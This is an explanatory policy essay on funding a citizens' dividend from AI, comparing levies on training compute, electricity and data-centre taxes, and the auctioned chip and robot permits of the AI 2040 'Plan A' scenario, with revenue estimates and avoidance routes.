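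Many people who worry about frontier AI are most concerned about a catastrophe, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control. In principle the charge would equal the expected damage. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and a training run has one chance in a million of leading to it, the charge should be $10 million, at most 8% of the cost of a run of 10^26 FLOP. If the chance is one in 10,000, the charge should be $1 billion, at least 1.8 times the cost of that run, and would stop most runs. Nobody can say confidently which probability is closer to the truth. Barnes and Breslow's range of carbon prices, from about $20 to more than $400 a ton, was narrow by comparison.

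A charge per FLOP is also badly aimed at this kind of danger. Two training runs of the same size can produce a harmless weather model and a model that finds security flaws in banks, and the developer's safeguards matter as much as the size. Some of the danger comes after training, when people use the model. A domestic levy that drove training to a country with weaker rules could increase the risk to everyone, including the people receiving the dividend. Safety rules aimed at dangerous abilities avoid or reduce these problems, but they don't raise money.

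It is also unclear why compensation for risk should be a dividend. People do have a claim against those who endanger them without their consent, and equal shares seem fair because a catastrophe could hit anyone. But most people would presumably prefer less danger to a few hundred dollars a year. A dividend would also give them a financial interest in more training, a problem the Sky Trust avoided by fixing the cap first.

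Another harm is the loss of jobs. Korinek and Lockwood discuss work by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who argue that when redistribution is costly, governments should discourage technologies that replace workers and encourage those that make workers more productive. The same reasoning could support a tax on compute, but compute goes into both kinds of technology, and a levy on training would fall on both. The argument also weakens as AI improves, because once machines do almost everything better than people, no tax will steer companies back to hiring people.

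Strain on the electricity grid comes closest to what Barnes had in mind. When a new data centre uses up a region's spare capacity, other customers may pay more or wait longer for a connection. A charge for connecting or for using power at peak times would make developers pay for this harm. But the people harmed live in that region, so they have a better claim to the money than the whole country does, and the utility may need it to build new lines. An aluminium smelter that used as much power would do the same harm and should pay the same charge.

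The carbon dioxide from power stations is a global problem, and the original Sky Trust would work for it without any changes. A gas-fired plant emits roughly 0.4 kilograms for each kilowatt-hour, so at $100 a tonne the charge for running an H100 would be about 6 cents an hour. Developers would pay it through their electricity bills, and nobody would have to define a training run. The charge would add about 2% to 4% to the cost of training.

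## A levy on training runs

The most direct AI version of Barnes's charge would make frontier developers pay for the compute they use to train their models. The law would have to define the unit being charged for, someone would have to count it, and developers would have good reason to reduce the count.

### What to count

| Base | Who holds the records | What developers already disclose | Main weakness |
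|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | The developer | To the EU, an estimate for each large model | Outsiders can't easily check it |
| Chip-hours | The cloud company, or the developer if it owns the chips | To the EU, the training time | An hour on a new chip does far more work than an hour on an old one |
| Spending on compute | Company accountants | Totals in accounts and share prospectuses, usually with inference mixed in | Companies that own their chips can choose the internal price |
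| Electricity | The utility | To the EU, known or estimated energy use | A meter can't tell training from anything else |

Regulators already use FLOP, so it looks like the natural unit for a levy, but developers have to calculate it because no meter records it. They can multiply their chips' peak speed by utilisation and hours run, or multiply the operations the model's design needs for each token by the number of tokens. An outsider would need the developer's own logs to check either calculation. A flat charge would also fall unevenly, since $50 million on a run of 10^26 FLOP would add 42% to the cost of the cheapest such run and 9% to the cost of the most expensive.

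Chip-hours are easier to check when a developer rents its chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, because the cloud company sends a bill. Google, Meta and SpaceX own their chips, so a tax inspector would have to rely on their internal logs.

Electricity is the easiest to measure, but it is a small part of the cost. A charge on power would have to be 11 to 21 cents per kilowatt-hour to match a 10% levy on the rent of an H100, while the power itself costs about 8 cents.

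The remaining option is to tax spending. A levy set as a percentage of spending needs no adjustment when chips improve, and developers that spend less on training pay less. It is harder to apply to a company like Google, which doesn't bill itself for using its own compute. Faivre and Cen (2026) warn in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of possible AI taxes, that a percentage tax on purchases of data-centre compute would encourage large firms to build their own data centres. They suggest a per-unit charge on compute that a firm supplies to itself.

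Another option is to tax data-centre operators on their revenue, as staff working for Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, have proposed. For the largest companies, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would set a minimum revenue figure, calculated as costs plus a profit margin. Suppose a data centre's chips and buildings lose $200 million of value in a year, its power and wages cost $60 million, and the law sets a margin of 20%. The owner would then pay tax on at least $312 million of revenue, even if its internal accounts valued the service at $150 million.

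A levy on training alone also requires separating training from inference within the same company. The American research tax credit could help a little. It can cover computers that companies rent for research, so a developer that understated its research compute to escape the levy would lose some of the credit. But a 50% levy would cost far more than the credit is worth. Wyden's draft bill, published in October 2026, would also deny data centres the research credit, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026).

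### What the compute laws already collect

The EU, California and New York all use FLOP to decide which developers face extra duties. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a possible systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer must also document the compute, training time and known or estimated energy consumption, and give these documents to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission's guidance accepts FLOP estimates within 30% of the true figure. That is accurate enough to decide whether a model is very large, but it could leave $30 million of a $100 million levy in dispute.

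California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law doesn't require them to publish how much compute they used. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same 10^26 threshold. These laws would help a tax authority identify who should pay, but only the EU's rules produce records that could serve as something like a tax base, and American tax inspectors have no right to see them. A 2023 order by President Biden required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

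Faivre and Cen think thresholds of this kind are too brittle for a tax, because firms will restructure to stay under them. They also ask who counts as a developer when nearly every downstream company does some training of its own. A levy on all training might lead those companies to use a model without adapting it, even if adapting it would make it work better.

A sensible levy would charge each company a percentage of everything it spends on research and training compute, rather than charging for individual models. Chip owners would owe a minimum, similar to the one Wyden's staff propose. If the first $1 billion a year were exempt, universities and most startups would pay nothing, and no company would face a sudden bill for going slightly over a limit.

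### How much it would raise

No public figure covers all five leading developers, so the base has to be estimated. OpenAI expected early in 2026 to spend $32 billion on training that year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), and its total for the year will probably be around $30 billion. In 2025 about 60% of its compute spending went on research and training, by Epoch AI's estimate. If the share is the same in 2026, that makes $18 billion. (The share looks plausible. If inference costs Anthropic 20% to 30% of its revenue, as its recent margins suggest, then between 48% and 66% of the third quarter's compute went on other things, mostly training.)

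OpenAI and Anthropic together spend about $50 billion. At the end of 2025 Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI used about 9% more compute than those two did. If the three spend at the same rate per chip, they add $55 billion, for a total of $105 billion. The total could easily be wrong by a third in either direction, partly because Google makes its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin.

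The table shows the yearly payment to each of roughly 270 million American adults. It does not account for the exemption, which would remove about $5 billion from the widest base.

| What the levy covers | Base in 2026 | 10% levy | 10% levy, a quarter of the base gone | 50% levy | 50% levy, a quarter of the base gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs, five developers | about $10 billion | $4 | $3 | $19 | $14 |
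| All research and training compute, OpenAI and Anthropic | about $50 billion | $19 | $14 | $93 | $69 |
| All research and training compute, five developers | about $105 billion | $39 | $29 | $194 | $146 |

The first row assumes that final runs take 9.6% of research and training compute, which was OpenAI's share in 2024 according to Epoch AI. A levy on only the runs behind released models would raise barely enough to cover the cost of mailing the dividend cheques.

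Even the last row is generous, because it assumes that developers would spend as much on compute as they did before the levy. A company with a fixed training budget of $150 million would respond to a 50% levy by buying $100 million of compute and paying $50 million in tax. If all five did this, the base would fall to $70 billion and the dividend to $130, or $97 if a quarter of the base also went abroad. Companies could also deduct the levy from their taxable profits. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, the Treasury would lose up to a fifth of the levy revenue through lower corporate tax, although a company with no profit has no corporate tax to reduce.

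Anthropic would have trouble paying the 50% rate. It would owe about $9 billion a year, and its operating profit in its best quarter so far was less than $1 billion. It would have to train less, charge more or raise more money from investors.

The base is growing quickly, however. Epoch AI finds that compute spending has been rising about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI's early forecast implied slower growth, with training spending roughly doubling from 2026 to about $65 billion in 2027. If all five developers doubled their spending, a 10% levy would pay each adult $78 and a 50% levy $389. To pay every adult $1,000, the amount Alaskans received in 2025, a 10% levy would need a base of $2.7 trillion. That is three and a half times the $770 billion that the largest cloud companies were on course to invest this year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

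### How the base could shrink

#### Cheaper training

Gordon and Patel write in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, published by the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, that the base of a levy on training compute "shrinks as that training grows more efficient". So far, though, developers have used each gain in efficiency to train larger models and run more experiments, and their spending has risen several times over. Spending could fall if larger models stop being worth the money, or if investors stop paying for them. A dividend that depended on the levy would then fall in the same year that the AI industry got into trouble.

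#### Inference and smaller runs

A developer can improve a model's answers by training it more or by using more inference, which lets it reason longer before it replies. Suppose the same improvement costs $100 million in extra training or $120 million in extra inference. Without a levy, the developer chooses training. A 50% levy on training raises that cost to $150 million, so the developer chooses inference. The government then collects nothing from the improvement, which uses $20 million more in chips and power than it would have without the levy.

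A developer could avoid the levy more cheaply by describing much of its reinforcement learning as inference, because the chips do nearly the same work in both. It could also log its customers' conversations and train on them later, so that the same computation would serve both purposes. An inspector would then have to decide how much of it was training. Taxing inference as well would remove the need to tell the two apart, but it would raise the cost of every use of AI. According to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, proposed a tax on tokens in August 2026, with a rate that depends on the unemployment rate.

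Splitting a large training run into smaller ones avoids a levy only if the threshold applies to each model separately. A developer could train four specialised models with 9×10^25 FLOP each and add a small program that sends each question to the right one. The total would be 3.6×10^26 FLOP, but no model would reach a threshold of 10^26. California's rule, which counts later training of the same model, would not add the four models' compute together. A levy on a company's total spending would cover all four if it treated companies under common control as one.

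#### Learning from other models' outputs

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this openly in early 2025, when it improved several small models with about 800,000 examples produced by its larger R1. Even if each example were 10,000 tokens long, the total would be 8 billion tokens. Faivre and Cen cite a figure of 15 trillion tokens for the training of Meta's Llama 3 models, nearly 2,000 times as many. This comparison understates the training behind DeepSeek's small models, because DeepSeek started from models that other companies had already trained. Still, it shows how a company could get much of the value of an expensive training run while doing very little taxable training itself.

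When a developer distills a model by training it on a stronger model's answers, the public would still receive the levy paid by the company that trained the stronger model. But if distillation became the cheaper route, fewer companies would pay for the original training. When New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in 2025, it tried to close a similar gap in safety rules by covering models distilled from frontier models if the compute cost more than $5 million. A tax could copy that rule, but the tax authority would need proof of where the training data came from, and a foreign developer that collected the answers through ordinary customer accounts would be unlikely to provide it.

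#### Relocation

Supporters often reply that data centres can't move. A data centre depends on its grid connection, which may have taken years to get. In *The Intelligence Dividend*, which proposes a small fee on power, Valenti (2026) calls data centres the least mobile asset in the modern economy but concedes that the next one can be built anywhere.

A developer can avoid a levy on training without moving any hardware, which it could not do with a levy on data centres. It can move training to foreign data centres that it already rents and move the inference they were running to the United States. Its American chips stay in use, but the levy no longer applies to the training, and customers notice at most a slight delay.

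Congress could close this gap by charging American developers for their training anywhere in the world. That would give exempt foreign developers an advantage and American ones a reason to develop their next model in a foreign subsidiary. Congress could also charge for the training behind any model sold in the United States, wherever the training took place, but officials would then have to verify runs in countries that have no reason to help them. Faivre and Cen note that consumption taxes are harder to avoid by relocating because customers don't move as easily as computation, but those taxes raise the price of using AI.

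How much training would move abroad depends on the rate. A 10% levy on $10 billion of training would cost developers $1 billion a year, and they could instead spend some of that on lawyers and data centers abroad. But developers need chips, power and permits, which are also scarce abroad, and the United States controls exports of the most advanced chips. Losing a quarter of the base seems a reasonable guess for a 10% levy but rather optimistic for a 50% one.

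### Charges on data centres

Legislators have mostly avoided these problems by charging data centres instead of training.

| Charge | Status | Rate | Cost per H100-hour | Yearly yield | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's tax | In force from July 2026 to June 2028 | 1.1 cents per kWh | 1.5 cents | $600 million | State budget |
| Salinas bill | Introduced in August 2026 | 1 cent per kWh | 1.4 cents | $1.76 billion | Public land, housing, clean-up, infrastructure |
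| Wyden excise | Draft bill published in October 2026 | "Low single-digit" percentage of revenue | 4.5 to 9 cents, if the rate is 3% | No estimate in the white paper | Help for workers |
| Intelligence Dividend | Private proposal of July 2026 | $2 to $5 per MWh | 0.3 to 0.7 cents | $1 billion to $5 billion worldwide by about 2030 | Permanent fund, later dividends |

#### Virginia

Virginia has more data centres than any other state, and its new tax on their electricity is apparently the first in the country. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) covers data centres with at least one megawatt of power and cooling capacity, whether or not they run AI, except facilities that mainly provide internet access or communications. The utility adds the tax to the bill as a separate line, and whoever is responsible for the account pays it. Data centres with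 their own generators owe the tax too, and must report their use every quarter and pay the state directly. Because the law defines data centres and uses existing meters, it doesn't need to define AI.

The Virginia General Assembly expects to collect $600 million a year from the tax, which implies that data centres use about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The state must refund anything above $600 million a year to the operators, so its revenue from the tax can't grow with the industry. If consumption doubled, operators would pay $1.2 billion and get about half of it back, and the effective rate would fall to 0.55 cents per kilowatt-hour.

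The money goes into Virginia's general fund, but paying it out would give each resident about $68. That is more than each American adult would get from the 10% levy on training, even though the tax adds only 0.5% to 1% to the cost of an hour on an H100. The state collects so much per person because it hosts data centres that serve the whole world, and most states could not do the same.

The tax already helps to lower health insurance rates for about 200,000 people. Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, an opinion column in Cardinal News, worries that this could give Virginia a reason to want more data centres. Alaska's experience suggests the worry is reasonable when a government pays for services directly from resource income. Virginia's cap weakens the incentive, because once the tax brings in $600 million, another data centre adds nothing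 to the state's share. The state would still lose money if many of them left.

#### Proposals in Congress

The bill by Andrea Salinas, a Democratic congresswoman from Oregon, would apply nearly the same rate across the country to data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. She estimates that it would raise $1.76 billion a year, which is about $6.50 per adult. A related bill by Senator Mark Warner, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, would require operators to report their electricity and water use, and the federal government could use those records for such a tax.

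Wyden's excise would take a percentage of data centres' revenue, so unlike a tax on power, it would rise with the rental price of chips. It would exclude internet infrastructure, small corporate computer rooms and small local operators that don't sell to the biggest cloud companies. All but the largest operators would get relief for equipment installed before 2024. If $1 million of a data centre's equipment dated from 2023 and $4 million from 2025, the tax would be 20% lower. The special minimum would apply to companies with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets, and to data centres that mostly serve one customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services. These suggested thresholds would probably cover every leading AI developer. The staff would make American customers withhold tax from payments to data centres in space, but had not settled how to treat ordinary foreign data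 centres, which are a much likelier way to avoid the tax.

A 3% tax on the roughly $80 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic spend on compute in 2026 would raise about $2.4 billion, or $9 per adult, if all of that spending took place in the United States. The full base would be much larger, since the tax would also cover other companies' cloud computing, storage and websites. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, more than three times what the five leading developers use.

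Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson (2026) point out in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that a tax on revenue is charged without deducting costs. They wrote for the Tax Foundation, a research group that favours low and simple taxes. A 4% tax would take 40% of the profit of an operator that keeps $10 of every $100 in sales, and twice the profit of one that keeps $2. At the 33% margin that Google Cloud reported in mid-2026, it would take 12% of profit. The companies with the smallest rents would therefore pay the highest share of their profits, unless they could raise their prices.

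#### The Intelligence Dividend

Of these proposals, only Valenti's was designed to pay a dividend. Valenti, a product manager from Pennsylvania's coal country, would charge facilities that draw more than 25 megawatts and whose main equipment is AI chips. The law would add up the power drawn by sites with the same owner, so operators couldn't avoid the charge by building many smaller ones. The money would go into a permanent trust, which would invest it and pay every citizen an equal share of the expected real return.

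Valenti uses the Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, as an example. One group of companies owns the buildings, Crusoe operates them, Oracle supplies some 400,000 Nvidia chips and OpenAI rents the compute. At full size the campus would use 9 to 10 million megawatt-hours a year. At the $2 rate, Crusoe would pay $18 million to $20 million a year, about 4% of the power bill, and would pass the cost on through its contracts. In the two years after construction began, several companies considered, leased or abandoned parts of the site. A charge on any of those companies would have had to follow these changes, whereas the electricity goes through the same meter whoever the tenants are.

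The rate is low enough that it would hardly affect where companies build. Ordinary differences in power prices between regions are 20 to 50 times as large, which implies differences of $40 to $100 per megawatt-hour. Virginia's tax, at $11, is also well below that range. But a charge on power equivalent to a 10% levy on compute would be $107 to $214 per megawatt-hour, more than even the largest of these regional differences.

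Valenti admits that the power fee would raise too little to pay anyone in its first decade. Based on the electricity use implied by Salinas's estimate, the American share would be $350 million to $880 million a year, or $1 to $3 per adult. The large payments would come from a second charge, on company profits above about $275 billion a year, a level no company has yet reached, so the power fee would mainly set up the fund. Valenti also cites Alaska as evidence that universal cheques are politically hard to cut, but Alaska has cut its dividend.

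### The objections and the replies

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that supports faster adoption of new technology, opposes any tax on compute. The first reason Ostertag (2026) gives in ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, published in June 2026, is productivity. The Congressional Budget Office expects American output per hour to grow by only 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035, compared with rates that often exceeded 3% in the 1960s. Ostertag argues that a tax would slow the spread of AI in drug development, weather forecasting and fraud detection, especially among small firms. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo made a similar point to the Wall Street Journal, according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026).

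How much this matters depends on the rate. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If 60% of that went to training, a 10% levy would cost it about 3.5% of revenue, and passing it all on would raise prices by roughly that much. A small business would hardly notice. A 50% levy would raise prices by about 17%, which is a more serious increase. Neither figure includes the loss from developers training better models later or not at all, which may well be larger.

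Ostertag also argues that the levy would push investment abroad, to places such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates, without slowing AI worldwide. This is a good objection to using the levy to give workers time to adjust. It also applies to the dividend, which doesn't require AI to slow down but does require the tax base to stay in the country.

The remaining two objections concern jobs. ITIF denies that AI is eroding tax revenue from wages. Ostertag writes that labour's share of national income has fallen by only about 0.1% a year over 73 years, and would have to drop by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue fell. But a slower decline would also matter, because revenue could grow more slowly than the economy and the cost of public services. Ostertag calls mass unemployment extremely unlikely and estimates that at most 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation.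 That estimate dates from 2017, before any large language model existed, so it is weak evidence of what AI can do in 2026.

The case for a dividend doesn't depend on either prediction. Andrew Yang, who ran for president on a promise of a universal basic income, told the Journal that the biggest AI companies pay too little tax for the wealth they gain, and that any new revenue should go straight to ordinary people. This argument holds even if everyone keeps their job, but, like Weinzierl's point about legitimacy, it supports a profits tax at least as well as a levy on training. Faivre and Cen, who favour taxing AI, think a tax meant to share gains may fit best on profits or revenue, where the gains arrive, whereas frontier training compute suits a fee that pays for safety oversight.

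Gordon and Patel at the Tax Policy Center object that a tax on AI cannot do much to slow AI and also raise a lot of money, because slowing AI shrinks the tax base. This conflict mostly disappears for a levy meant only to pay a dividend. Their stronger argument is that other taxes would raise far more. They cite projections by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner in which AI lowers federal debt 30 years from now by 39 to 49 percentage points of national income. Debt would still rise from 101% of national income to at least 126%, but it would fall below its present level if the government taxed the gains to capital at the same rates as ordinary income. Gordon and Patel therefore recommend higher taxes on company profits, capital gains and inheritances, and warn that a narrow AI tax might persuade people that Congress had solved the problem.

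Supporters answer that a levy could accompany a higher corporate tax rate, which is how Wyden's staff describe their plan. Public Citizen's *Response to Senator Wyden's Data Center Public Investment excise tax proposal* (2026) backs the plan and asks for a further excise on data centres' energy use. Valenti replies that large technology firms already reduce their taxes by moving intellectual property to places like Ireland, which they can't do with a data centre.

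Valenti also tells critics that a charge can't be both too small to matter and large enough to kill innovation. That is true of any single rate, but the critics' two complaints can apply to different rates, and the figures for training support them. A 10% rate would pay each adult $39 and probably do little harm, while a 50% rate would pay up to $194 but could do a lot of harm.

### Passing it through the Senate

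A levy has a large political advantage over a licensing system for AI because it could pass the Senate by a simple majority through budget reconciliation. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, because any senator can otherwise filibuster to block a final vote. In reconciliation, Congress first passes a budget resolution that tells committees to change taxes or spending by certain amounts. The Senate can then debate the resulting bill for at most 20 hours. The bill still needs a majority in the House and the president's signature. Faivre and Cen count this easier route through the Senate among the main reasons to regulate AI through taxes.

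A dividend could also pass through reconciliation, since it is public spending. The cheques of up to $1,400 that most Americans received in 2021 came from a reconciliation bill. But under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to some other purpose, and keeping it then takes 60 votes. A tax rate and a payment would be safe from this objection, but trustees with legal duties to future generations, or a requirement that developers report on safety, might not be.

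The rule also forbids adding to the deficit after the period the bill covers, usually ten years. Because companies would deduct the levy from their taxable profits, a law that paid out every dollar it collected would cost the Treasury money. Canada's budget officer found a similar loss in a scheme that returned everything it raised. Congress would have to hold back perhaps a fifth of the revenue or tax the dividend, as Barnes proposed.

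A later majority can use the same procedure to take the levy away. In 2022 Democrats used reconciliation to create a federal charge on methane leaking from oil and gas operations, and the bill passed the Senate 51 to 50. In 2025 Republicans used reconciliation to postpone the charge until 2034, and their bill passed by the same margin.

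## Auctioned permits for compute, with a citizens' dividend

Instead of charging a levy, a government could auction a fixed number of permits for compute, as the Sky Trust would have done for carbon. The closest AI version is Plan A, the scenario in *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, published in July 2026. In Plan A, governments limit the number of new AI chips and robots and auction the right to add them. The United States pays most of its proceeds to American adults as a Citizen's Dividend.

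The six authors recommend Plan A rather than predict it, but they do predict what would happen if governments adopted it. The dividend figures are therefore forecasts that depend on a policy the authors consider unlikely. They put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six.

### How the permits would work

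In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence, AI that is smarter than people in every way. Companies must publish their AI research and let inspectors see what their data centres are used for. This delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI keeps improving until the mid-2030s, when it outperforms top human experts, and the countries then hold it at that level for several years. Even before that, AI can do so much work that companies want enormous numbers of chips to run it and robots to do its physical tasks.

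The countries limit both. They confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, where inspectors watch factories much as they watch data centres, and they let the production of robots and compute grow no more than fourfold a year. The American cap for 2032 is 80 million robots and as much compute as 5 billion H100 chips. (Rodriguez and Cox describe a tighter limit of one doubling a year, which may apply to a later stage.)

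Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* explains that governments auction the permits and companies can then trade them. Trading moves a permit from a company that would earn $10,000 with it to one that would earn $30,000, but the government collects only what bidders paid at the auction. By 2032, buyers in the scenario are so desperate that a permit for one robot costs around $200,000.

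Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* describes a dividend that would start at $45,000 per adult in 2032 and reach $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. The United States would also pay the roughly 4 billion adults in other countries an average of $1,200 a year, rising to $10,000 by 2035. China would receive nothing because it would have its own AI boom.

Barnes hoped that dividend cheques would keep a carbon cap in place, and the dividend in Plan A has a similar purpose. The blogger Zvi explains in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the authors rejected a complete halt to AI development because they thought an agreement to stop would be unstable. They preferred an agreement that allows some progress and gives people a share of the gains.

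### How a cap creates rent

Suppose a chip costs $30,000 to supply, including a normal return for everyone who helps to make it. Without a cap, companies buy chips until the last buyer values one at just $30,000. If the government then caps the number of chips so that the last buyer values one at $50,000, that buyer will pay up to $20,000 for a permit, and this sets the permit price for everyone. The $20,000 is a scarcity rent, which comes from the legal limit on supply rather than any improvement in the chip.

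The table extends the example. It assumes that 3 million chips a year would be sold without a cap, and that each additional 100,000 chips lowers the value of the last chip by $2,000.

| Chips allowed per year | Value to the last buyer | Permit price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million or more | $30,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 2.5 million | $40,000 | $10,000 | $25 billion |
| 2 million | $50,000 | $20,000 | $40 billion |
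| 1.5 million | $60,000 | $30,000 | $45 billion |
| 1 million | $70,000 | $40,000 | $40 billion |
| 300,000 | $84,000 | $54,000 | $16 billion |

A cap of 3 million chips or more does not limit purchases, so it raises nothing. Tightening the cap raises revenue until the cap reaches 1.5 million. Below that, the higher permit price no longer makes up for the smaller number of permits. At a cap of 2 million, the public receives $40 billion, but buyers give up a million chips that would have been worth $10 billion more than they cost.

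A government that wanted to slow AI down might need a very tight cap. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) gives a best guess that cutting research compute tenfold would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. A tenfold cut corresponds to the last row of the table, where revenue is about a third of the maximum. People who depended on the dividend would have a reason to ask for a looser cap.

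Chip makers may also take some of the rent. If Nvidia had no serious competitor, it could respond to a cap of 2 million by raising its price from $30,000 to nearly $50,000, leaving permits worth almost nothing. Competition between chip designers would shift the rent back to permit revenue. But Nvidia's 67% operating margin suggests that it already charges far more than its costs, and a government would want to know how much more it could charge before counting on permit revenue.

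### Do the dividend figures add up?

The cap, the permit price and the dividend allow a rough check, which is not the AI Futures Project's own calculation.

Paying $45,000 to 270 million adults would cost about $12 trillion, nearly two-fifths of US GDP in 2026. If all 80 million robots need a permit that year, at $200,000 each, the permits raise $16 trillion and the dividend uses three-quarters of it, which fits the scenario's promise to pay out the majority of the fees. If the cap instead applies to the total number of robots in use and only new robots need permits, a fourfold increase to 80 million means 60 million permits and $12 trillion, so the dividend uses all the robot permit revenue. The payments to other countries would cost another $4.8 trillion. Compute permits could cover that, since every $1,000 on the price of a permit for one H100 equivalent raises another $3.75 trillion to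 $5 trillion.

The 2032 figures are therefore consistent with one another, but they rely heavily on robots, so they don't show that compute alone could pay such a dividend. If the United States sold permits for 5 million H100 equivalents in a year at $20,000 each, the auction would raise $100 billion, or about $370 per adult. That is almost twice the $194 from the highest levy on training, but the auction would charge everyone who buys AI chips, not just the five leading developers.

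The later figures are harder to assess. The dividend rises 22-fold between 2032 and 2035. If the caps rise fourfold a year, the number of permits rises 64-fold, so the average price would fall by about two-thirds. If the caps only double each year, the price would almost triple. Rodriguez and Cox put economic growth at about 85% a year by 2032–33. At that rate the economy would grow 6.3-fold by 2035, so the dividend's share of it would have to more than triple. That could happen if AI does 85% of the work by 2035, as in the scenario, because income that used to go to workers would go to the owners of machines. A dividend of $1 million per adult would cost $270 trillion, more than twice the world's current annual output.

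### What Plan A needs

#### An international agreement

If only the United States capped chips, a company without an American permit could buy the same chip for $30,000 and install it in Canada. It would pay no more for an American permit than the location was worth to it, perhaps $2,000 for faster connections and familiar courts. The other $18,000 of rent would exist only if other countries had caps too. Relocation, which would erode a national levy on training, would here lower the price of every permit.

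Plan A's agreement starts with the United States and China and would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. Each country regulates its own companies, and the others can verify what it does. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese developers largely build on American progress, so this might slow AI in both countries. But it would be worse for the dividend than a joint agreement, because companies could avoid paying for permits by building abroad until China and others joined.

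Treaties need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Friedman lists other obstacles in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*: private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, courts hear claims about property, and states influence energy and construction. A president could sign an agreement without the Senate, but a later president could abandon it. Congress might be able to authorise the auction itself through budget reconciliation, as it did for radio spectrum in 2025. Rules for inspecting data centres would be much harder to pass that way because of the Byrd rule.

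Barnes's plan depended on a treaty too, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol.

#### Chips that governments can count

About 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that their owners could declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and verification would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Permits would use the same records, and a government could collect the money before the chips were switched on.

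Ordinary consumer chips are a possible gap. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that if their production roughly doubled, a group could collect enough of them to matter without anyone noticing. Plan A suggests that governments could then cap these chips too, or require manufacturers to redesign them so that nobody could use them to train AI. Redesigned chips would need no permit.

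A permit for each chip avoids one difficulty of a training levy, because companies need the permit whatever they use the chip for. Kokotajlo suggests an interim rule requiring companies to use 80% of their compute for customers and at most 20% for research and development. OpenAI and Anthropic are spending about $50 billion of their combined $80 billion compute budget on research and training in 2026. With the same total budget, the rule would reduce that to $16 billion, and a 10% levy on it would pay each adult $6 instead of $19. The companies would still need the same number of chip permits.

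#### Very fast growth

In the scenario, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year, according to a footnote quoted in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's launch post. The American compute cap for 2032 is 250 times the AI computing power that Epoch AI estimates the world has now. If chips still used as much electricity as an H100 does, 5 billion of them would need roughly the average output of all the world's power stations, and about twice that with their servers and cooling. Newer chips do far more work per kilowatt-hour, but the construction required would still be enormous.

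A permit cap that allows production to quadruple raises money only if companies would otherwise more than quadruple it. Factories can't yet come close to that, and as long as factory capacity is the limit, the companies that own the factories collect the scarcity rent.

Zvi thinks the economic projections are too optimistic but not crazy, and that the plan would survive much smaller effects. That seems right for inspections and published research, but the dividend is much more sensitive, because the permit price is a chip's value to the last buyer minus the chip's full cost. If that value fell by a fifth, from $50,000 to $40,000, the permit price would halve, from $20,000 to $10,000.

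### Dividing the cap and pricing the permits

Every percentage point of the American robot cap in 2032 is worth $160 billion at the scenario's price. Negotiators would be dividing money as well as limiting risk, with no obvious rule for how to divide it. China has more than four times as many people as the United States, so a cap per person would give China most of the compute, although American companies now lead in it. A cap based on what each country already has would favour the United States in compute and China in factory robots. Negotiators would also have to agree on whether other machines that replace workers, such as self-driving cars and parcel-sorting conveyors, count as robots. They could agree on data centres first and leave robots for a later deal, but then the dividend would lose its largest source of money.

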